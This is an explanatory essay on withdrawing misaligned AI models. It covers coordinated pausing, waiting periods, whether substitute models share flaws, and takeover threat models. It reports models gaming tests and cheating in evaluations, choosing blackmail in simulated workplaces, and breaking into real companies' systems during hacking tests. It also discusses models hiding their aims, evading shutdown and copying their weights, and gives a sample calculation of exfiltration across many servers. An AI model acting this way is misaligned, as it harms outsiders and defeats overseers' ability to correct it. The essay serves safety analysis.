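| Anthropic, February 2026 | it is not in the lead, or does not think the risk of catastrophe significant | regular public reports on risk |

OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than its rival stops it from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but gives less protection against a gradual weakening by both companies. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards to just above the rival's, the rival can cite that change as a reason to relax its own, and OpenAI can then do so again. A rule that compared each change with a fixed level would prevent this.

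The reasoning behind all these clauses applies to misuse, but not to a model that exceeds its instructions. A rival's release of an unsafe model is no evidence that a developer's own model has become safer, so a developer that cited competitors to keep a deceptive model on sale would be misusing such a clause.

### Pausing together

If rivals stopped at the same time, users could not simply move to an equally dangerous model. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way of arranging this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

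1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. The other developers receive notice of the result and pause related activities of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate safety precautions in place.
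5. Developers resume the paused work only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of pausing, which differ in what makes a company comply. Pausing could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction. Developers could instead agree in advance on the conditions for pausing, or they could hire the same auditor and all pause if any one of their models failed its tests. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

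RogerDearnaley's figures help to show why an agreement in advance matters. Suppose that a pause by every developer would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent, and that *q* is the probability that the others follow a company that stops. Stopping is the better choice if

0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8,

which requires *q* to be above two-thirds. A company that stops and hopes for the best is unlikely to be that confident. One that holds signed agreements, or that knows the law binds its competitors too, might be.

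Alaga and Schuett considered antitrust law a serious obstacle to their scheme, because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. A legal requirement to pause would largely avoid that problem and would also bind companies that had never volunteered, but a national law would not bind developers abroad. Their scheme also responds to dangerous capabilities rather than bad conduct. If a company's model deceived its testers, the company would have to notify the others of a different kind of failure, and they would need to check their own models for it before they knew whether they had any reason to pause.

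The law that Amodei proposed in November partly resembles the strictest version, because it would let governments block the release, training and internal use of models that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A regulator would still act against one model at a time, so the law would create a joint pause only if the regulator applied the same standard to every company at once.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

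On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security around its model weights. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

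Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic kept its existing models on sale and moved more than 100 technical staff to other projects, including alignment. Amodei also said that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved. Holding back releases is a larger commercial sacrifice than delaying training, since OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale less than two weeks earlier.

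The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate, given in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The rest disappears because Anthropic is postponing one training run, not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have. Waiting periods, in which a company does not use a new model for its own research, would do more, as the table shows. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14.

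| Measure | Estimated by | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Lifland | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
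| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | superintelligence | 126 days |

The last two rows come from Gould and Bostock (2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* uses the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. The waiting-period estimates also assume that companies keep to the wait for every new model until the milestone arrives, and one company experimenting with a waiting period cannot ensure that. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

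Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period gains so little time because research continues with the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. Similarly, OpenAI gave up little in its two decisions because it had a good older model. With a waiting period, the company's fallback model also limits how much time the public gains.

The figure of two to three days measures only the delay in capabilities. It leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves with better security and the extra alignment staff, which was the stated purpose of the pause. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had reached a natural break between training runs and would use the same computing power for later stages of training. Outsiders can't yet rule that out, though another commenter replied that staff would probably expose a pause that was only for show.

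In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained even a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the US would probably need an international agreement and should pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate one.

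## Does moving to another provider's model remove the misalignment?

Withdrawing a misaligned model protects its users only if the models they move to behave better. If those models have the same flaw, moving users does not remove it, just as a patient who switched from Vioxx to a similar painkiller may have kept the same heart risk.

### Where a flaw comes from

A flaw can enter during pretraining, during the later training that turns the resulting base model into a product, or in an update after release. As a rule, the later a flaw enters, the fewer other models have it.

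| Source of the flaw | Other models likely to have it |
|---|---|
| One update | later versions built on that update |
| The later training of one model | models from the same developer with similar later training |
| The base model | every model built on that base, whoever sells it |
| Answers used for distillation | students of the model that gave the answers |
| Methods or data that the whole industry uses | most providers' models |

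The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o belongs in the top row, because restoring the previous version solved most of the problem. OpenAI's plan to reuse the base model of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra makes sense only if that model's fault came from later training.

Reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check instead of doing the task, belongs in the bottom row. Suppose a model in training has to repair a program and gets a reward when the program passes its tests. If the model edits the tests so that they always report success, it gets the same reward as for an honest repair, and training makes it more likely to do so again. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers into their code or tamper with the tests. The large developers all train on tasks of this kind, so their models can each develop the same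 fault independently.

An experiment at Anthropic supports this explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then ran its own models in a simulation inspired by that attack. None of the models it sells reproduced the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking carried out parts of it.

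Even developers often can't trace a flaw to its source. Anthropic searched its training data to explain a serious fault in Claude Mythos 5 and found no single root cause. Customers and regulators can't see the training data, so they have to rely on testing.

### Running the same test on the substitutes

Before moving users to another model, the evaluator runs each likely substitute through the test that the withdrawn model failed. If only the withdrawn model fails, the flaw is specific to that model and users can move. If the substitutes fail about as often, moving users achieves little. If failure rates vary, the evaluator can at least steer users towards the model that fails least often. The test should use the same tasks, tools and instructions for every model, along with whatever safeguards customers of the substitutes will have.

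The test needs enough runs to catch a rare fault. If a model misbehaves in a share *g* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *g*)^*n*. If a fault appears in 1 per cent of runs, a test of 100 runs would miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a test of 300 runs 5 per cent of the time.

Tests on easy tasks can also miss misalignment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from several developers on long tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. It found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find. A substitute model therefore needs testing on tasks as hard as the hardest its new users will give it.

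Asking the substitute model how it behaved can't replace reading the record of its actions. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had tried to cheat described their actions as wrong less than half the time when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

An evaluator who tests after a withdrawal knows what to look for, unlike the developer before release. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave because none of them combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real. After a real incident, Anthropic built such a test to imitate it and ran the test on eight of its models.

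### Flaws that several providers' models share

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated workplaces. According to a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage when this was necessary to pursue their goals. In the best-known scenario, a model runs a company's email system and learns from the messages that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

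On this test, a customer who switched from Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.5 Flash would have gained nothing, and one who switched to GPT-4.1 would have gained little. OpenAI's o3 misunderstood the original scenario, but in an adapted version it used blackmail in only 9 per cent of runs, so the fault was common but not universal. The study gives little evidence of how often models behave this way in practice, because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave them few other options. Anthropic knew of no case in real use.

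Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 on a résumé-scoring task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, models choosing among the three wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size, and it reached 97 per cent for two Llama models, one built on the other. More accurate models also agreed more, which is a problem for anyone choosing a substitute, because users will want the most accurate models.

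*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looks like stronger evidence than it is. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and finds that the models' errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose that half the events happened and that two forecasters picked their probabilities at random between 0 and 1, without consulting each other. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts 1/12, so the errors would correlate at

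(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two forecasters with nothing in common would therefore have a correlation within the reported range. Overlapping training data may still play a part, as the paper suggests, but this correlation can't show that it does. Neither study measures misaligned conduct. They are relevant only because they test how similarly models with similar training behave.

#### The break-ins during security tests

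Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests that the companies disclosed in 2026. Most of the tests whose details are public were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a secret piece of text on a target computer. A set-up mistake gave Google's and Anthropic's models internet access that they were not supposed to have. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), a spokesperson for Irregular, which ran Google's tests, said the same security issues had led to the incidents with other developers' models.

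| Model | Conduct | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, then used a password leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | copied a real company's user data and deleted records | recognised the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise |
| Anthropic's internal research model | broke into outside accounts | stopped once it concluded they were real |
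| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | took over an outside machine and read one person's details | almost never raised the possibility |
| Google's Gemini | guessed passwords, or used ones it found in a public repository, to enter three companies' systems | stopped |

Meta gave less detail. It said its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service in a similar way to the earlier cases, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online.

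Models from several developers received similar exercises with the same kind of mistake, and models from each developer attacked outsiders' systems. The tests support the idea that the models share a flaw, a readiness to pursue a task beyond its proper limits, but they don't show how common it is. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records, and the company eventually found four incidents involving seven runs. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which a model reached the internet and left other people's systems alone.

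Ordinary customers would also have had more protection, because Anthropic's models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. The company found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

#### Cheating in 2026 tests

AISI measured a milder form of the same fault. It counted a run as cheating when a model left the scope of a hacking exercise or broke its rules to reach the goal, for example by searching the internet for the solution. Every model tested tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, in The Next Web, gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7.

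With 475 runs each, two models that cheat equally often could easily differ by up to about four points by chance. Only the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is larger. A customer who switched from the one that cheats more to the other might cut the cheating by a third but would not end it. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It concluded that the details of each model's training matter a good deal, so developers may be able to remove the fault.

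Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, all but one model cheated, and 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes involved cheating. Strict rules that made cheating an automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often after a warning. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own machinery. A customer could try stricter instructions before changing provider, but would have to test the result in either case.

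### How far the rates differ

The widest differences appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in file storage that several teams share. An agent cheated by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

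| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The four open-weight models on the list scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a substitute will behave.

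If Gemini 4 Neon were withdrawn and half its users moved to GPT-6.2 Astra and half to Grok 4.7, the average cheating rate of the models they used would be (0.8 + 50.9)/2, or about 26 per cent, more than three times Gemini 4 Neon's rate. The next table gives the average for other destinations.

| Where Neon's users go | Average rate of cheating, per cent |
|---|---|
| All to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| All to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
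| 60 per cent to Hydrogen, 30 to Astra, 10 to Grok 4.7 | 16.5 |
| Half to Astra, half to Grok 4.7 | 25.9 |
| All to Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |

If Astra and Grok 4.7 were the only choices, the withdrawal would increase cheating once more than 14 per cent of users picked Grok. The Sonnet launches suggest that many users would stay with the same developer, which in this case would also increase cheating. Google could prevent much of this by choosing the fallback model itself, since most customers would probably accept the default.

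The tracker's rates don't quite apply to the everyday work in the example, because Gray Swan's scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat that much ordinary work may not. The estimates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, the same as Fable 5.2, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be due to chance. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Neon and Grok 4.7. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

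A substitute that is better in one respect may be worse in another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on a different benchmark, which measures how well agents resist hidden instructions in the material they read. Someone who left Gemini because it cheated might therefore get an agent that outsiders can hijack more easily.

Anthropic's test of its own eight models shows both a shared flaw and a flaw specific to one model. Anthropic imitated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had uploaded the malicious package and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, followed by Opus 4.8 at 39 per cent, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 12 per cent.

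Every model had the fault to some degree, but it was far more severe in Mythos 5. Moving a Mythos 5 user to any of the other seven models would have at least halved the rate. A move to Fable 5 might have changed little except the safeguards, because it shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.

Anthropic is cautious about the exact order because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every run with severe harm the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The ranking also changes with the scenario. When Anthropic replayed the decisive moment of the Mythos 5 incident with other models, Opus 5 refused to continue every time. At the corresponding point in the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost always continued. An evaluator who had used only one of these scenarios could have rated Opus 5 the safest substitute or one of the worst, depending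 on which one they used.

### Substitutes trained on the withdrawn model

Distillation can pass on faults as well as capabilities from the teacher model to the student. A developer can reduce this by deleting the teacher's bad answers, such as those with flattery or cheating, before training the student, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this may not be enough.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on these numbers nevertheless sometimes said that cats were its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. They also used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure computer code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as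 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with under 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models begin with the weights θ₀, and let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the table of numbers that records how much each output moves when each weight changes slightly. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step that moves the student towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

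*η* · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where *η* is the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To find how far this change points in the same direction as Δ, multiply the two together:

Δ · (*η* · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η* · ‖*J*Δ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and normally moves it part of the way toward that change. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. The argument does not apply if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, because a change that produces a love of cats in one model may not produce it in the other. The calculation covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how strongly a trait will come through.

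*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes the cause, attributing the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. If so, the effect would matter less when a developer retrains all the weights, but it could still matter for the many customers who use low-cost fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains it there because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

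These results suggest that if a rival trained its own base model and then distilled the withdrawn one, its model has probably not inherited hidden traits, though it may have copied visible ones. A smaller model from the withdrawn model's own developer is more worrying if it shares the base and trained on the larger model's answers, because deleting bad answers would not have kept hidden traits from passing to it. The same applies when two companies build on one open-weight base, such as a Qwen model, and train on each other's output. Before moving users, an evaluator should therefore ask which base a substitute comes from and which models supplied its training data. When developers don't publish this, finding nothing wrong in number-like or filtered data is no reassurance, so the evaluator has to test the model's behavior.

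### Faults in the work left behind

A replacement model can also pick up a fault from the files it inherits, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated. When the agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

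Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those who had previously seen only an empty record.

Vaid studied agents that work together, so applying the result to a replacement model is an inference. But a company that changes providers usually keeps its code, notes and task histories, and the new model will read them. If the old model had been cheating, those files still contain examples of its shortcuts. The company should find and remove them before the new model starts work, then test it on the cleaned files, because a good score in an empty test environment may not hold in a workspace full of the old model's shortcuts.

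## Which kind of reversibility matters for correcting a misaligned system?

A company that finds shortcuts a misaligned model left in its files can remove them and switch to another model. Some researchers expect that the failure of a powerful enough system would leave nobody able to recover. If they are right, a withdrawal has to come before that system fails, and it matters which kind of withdrawal is still possible by then.

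### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued since at least 2022 that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. His reasoning has four steps:

1. At some point developers will run a system that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. All their earlier experiments have to use systems that could not.
3. The dangerous system will differ from the earlier ones in ways that affect its conduct, not least because it has a real chance of succeeding.
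4. Methods that worked on the earlier systems may therefore fail on the dangerous one, and nobody will be left to correct them.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that experiments teach a good deal but probably not enough, in reply to readers who concluded that they teach nothing. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) Similarly, a lender who sees someone repay ten dollars learns little about whether to trust them with a billion.

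NASA had decades of experience when it launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground could have reproduced those 11 months exactly.

Another of his examples is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which could receive software updates on Mars, so engineers could correct faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the antenna-pointing software, and they never regained contact. Similarly, a provider can correct many faults by withdrawing a model, but not a fault that prevents the withdrawal.

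Yudkowsky also warns against treating small recoveries as proof that people could recover from a large failure. France could have lost many battles in 1940 and fought on, but once Germany had conquered it, the French could not go back and extend their fortifications. Similarly, a hundred successful chatbot recalls would not show that a provider could recall a system able to resist.

The philosopher Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, asks whether such a try has to happen at all. He points out that having only one chance is alarming when failure is fairly likely and people cannot practise beforehand in similar conditions with lower stakes. The engineers who landed people on the Moon could practise this way. People who drink from a new bottle of water stake their lives on it not being poisoned, but they don't worry because it almost certainly isn't. The main disagreement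 is therefore over how closely weaker AI systems resemble the dangerous one, which neither side can yet measure.

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of this advantage, and the last column of the table adds the withdrawal that would help against each.

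| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it | Withdrawal that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | one AI agent acting alone | possible, and worth working for | that one model |
| Coordination | several agents acting together | harder | enough of the group to make it fail |
| Short-term correlation | several agents seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating | harder still | many models at once |
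| Long-term correlation | the same, over a long period | easier than the short-term kind | each model as people catch it |

Carlsmith counts all copies of a model that pursue the same goals as one agent, so withdrawing a hosted model removes a whole agent, provided that no copy has left the provider's computers. To prevent a unilateral advantage, he wants the rest of the world to stay strong enough to resist any single agent. But much of that strength might come from other AI agents, such as those defending networks against an AI hacker, and these agents could disempower people if they worked together. People could still withdraw one model, but they would rely on other models to enforce the withdrawal.

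### How withdrawal adds tries

Suppose that developers release a series of increasingly capable systems. System *i* has a probability *p*(*i*) of being misaligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe if it stays in use, and a provider would withdraw it in time with probability *w*(*i*). The chance of getting through the whole series is the product, over all the systems, of

1 − *p*(*i*) · (1 − *w*(*i*)).

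If *w* is zero, developers get no chance to try again after the first badly misaligned system. As *w* approaches 1, the developer of a bad system can recall it, with some embarrassment, and try again. The table uses invented figures for ten systems, with *p* at 20 per cent unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | Chance of no catastrophe, per cent |
|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw a system | 11 |
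| Providers withdraw 90 per cent of bad systems in time | 82 |
| The same, but only 20 per cent for the tenth system | 70 |
| Providers withdraw 90 per cent, and *p* halves with each new system | 96 |

The last row shows why learning matters as well as recovery. Even if each system is less risky than the last, disaster can become nearly certain over time if the risk falls too slowly. If the *n*th system carries a risk of 1/(*n* + 1), the chance of surviving *N* systems is 1/(*N* + 1), which shrinks towards zero. If the risk halves each time, the chance of survival levels off above zero. Withdrawals provide lasting safety only if developers find out what went wrong and remove the cause.

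The third row represents Yudkowsky's worry that a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe would also be better at hiding its aims and evading a shutdown. In that case, *w* would be lowest when people most needed it to be high. Recalls of weaker models cannot show how far *w* would fall.

A misaligned AI would have a similar problem, since a failed attempt to take over would expose it and give its provider a strong reason to withdraw it. This gives people some protection, because a cautious system might never try. But people would also have to defeat every later attempt by AI systems, since a single success would be enough for a takeover.

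### When withdrawing one model is enough

Withdrawing a misaligned model corrects the problem if four things are true:

1. Somebody notices the flaw in time.
2. The models that users move to do not have it.
3. The provider is willing to withdraw the model, or somebody can force it to.
4. The harm stops when access stops.

#### Noticing the flaw

A capable system with unwanted aims has a reason to behave well while people are watching, so its developers might see nothing wrong until they could no longer stop it. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists this imperceptibility among six properties that make an AI system hard to stop. The others are rapidity, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism, which includes making copies.

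The best reply is that deception takes skill, so a model that tries to deceive people will probably start before it can do it well. Developers would then catch its clumsy attempts and learn from them. This is plausible if abilities improve gradually. It is much less reassuring if they improve in jumps, or if a developer trains its model until the visible attempts disappear, because that training could teach the model to hide its attempts better, and developers would lose the warning.

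OpenAI noticed the flattery in its GPT-4o update within three days, but Anthropic learned how badly Mythos 5 could behave only after the model had broken into real systems. Both cases were easier than the one that worries Yudkowsky, because neither model seems to have been trying to hide a long-term plan.

#### Finding a substitute without it

Developers train their models in similar ways, and the simulated blackmail described earlier appeared in models from several companies. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, says that agents with a common weakness can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which looks like agreement to the people monitoring them. A company that checked a suspect model by comparing its answers with its likely replacement's could therefore miss a flaw that both models share.

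It can avoid that mistake by testing both models against a known standard of good conduct. Such tests have found large differences, even among Anthropic's own models, so users can gain a lot by switching to a model with a much milder form of the same flaw.

#### Getting the provider to act

A provider may not withdraw a misaligned model because it fears losing customers and influence to less careful rivals, or because its managers explain away the evidence. *Can't we just unplug it?* also raises the question of who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug something. A model's users, its developer and the governments concerned may want different things.

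A single hosted model is often easy to withdraw. Its developer can decide alone, and users usually lose little when good substitutes exist. If the developer refuses, its government can order the withdrawal, as the US did in June. Withdrawal is a less dependable remedy for a model that a company uses only for its own research, because customers and officials may never learn that anything went wrong.

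#### Ending the harm

A model might copy its weights to computers that its developer does not control. It might also leave hidden flaws in software it wrote, including the code that trains its successor. Switching off the original would then leave the copy running and the flaws in place.

Developers can make copying a model difficult. If a developer limited each server to sending one megabit per second, one server would need 46 days to send the 500 gigabytes of a compressed trillion-parameter model. But a thousand servers, each sending a different part, would need just over an hour, so the developer would have to monitor total traffic too. These limits also depend on software that a capable model might help write or learn to break into.

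When the fault is flattery or careless cheating, all four conditions can easily be met, because the model does nothing to prevent its own recall. A system that wanted to keep running would have a reason to hide its flaw, influence the staff who decide its future and copy itself, so the conditions would tend to fail together. Withdrawing the model is a good remedy for most of the faults seen so far, but an unreliable one for the fault that the first-critical-try argument is about.

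### When no single model is the problem

Being able to withdraw a capability matters more than being able to withdraw one model if the model's substitutes have the same flaw, or if society relies on AI decisions so widely that stopping any one system changes little. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrates the second possibility with a story about automated companies.

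In the story, software firms sell tools that advise managers. The tools turn out to do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and one of them develops software that improves the tools. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the staff. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they harm consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep using up farmland, water and air until people can no longer live.

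Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers' jobs go before managers' jobs. In another, the banks automate too, and governments find that they could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps pushing in the same direction, no matter which company takes each step.

Critch thinks that shutting down one AI system or company would not stop the process they are part of, and might be harder than changing the conditions they all work under. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one member from going. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him develop the idea, argues that the structure of a market, including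 its monopolies, regulation and unions, explains these outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms.

The companies Critch describes would have substitutes, as Fable 5's users did in June. If a regulator closed one vendor of management software, its customers would move to another.

Critch wants governments to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and create more cooperative ways of doing business, while developers also make individual systems safe. He does not conclude that governments should remove the capability, so his story counts against relying on model withdrawal more clearly than it supports capability withdrawal.

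Competition can explain why nobody manages to stop the companies in the story, but it doesn't fully explain why they do harm. An automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could compete just as hard and then spend its profits as they wished, and most shareholders want to stay alive. Either the companies' systems must have aims that their owners would reject, or the owners must put up with the damage because it falls on others first. In Critch's version, the systems' real objectives are hidden in networks of parameters that nobody can read, so the story does include a shared flaw.

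#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if each AI system did what its immediate users asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. If AI did nearly all the work, this dependence would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent, because these states need less from their citizens and so can give them less attention.

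Attempts to repair one social system can weaken another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state, which would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose influence, and an extreme one, in which they cannot afford food or land because machines can use both more profitably. They think that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

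Withdrawing any one model would have almost no effect on this process, but withdrawing the capability would stop much of the economy, and few people might be able to take over the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills once they think machines will soon have them. The option of working without AI could therefore deteriorate before AI had taken most of the jobs.

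#### Criticisms of the gradual account

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the most convincing versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If machines do the work, the income goes to their owners, who by default are human. Governments can tax any income that AI systems earn for themselves. Only dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies, and if their AI systems told them the truth, they would see their own loss of power coming and could agree to prevent it. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

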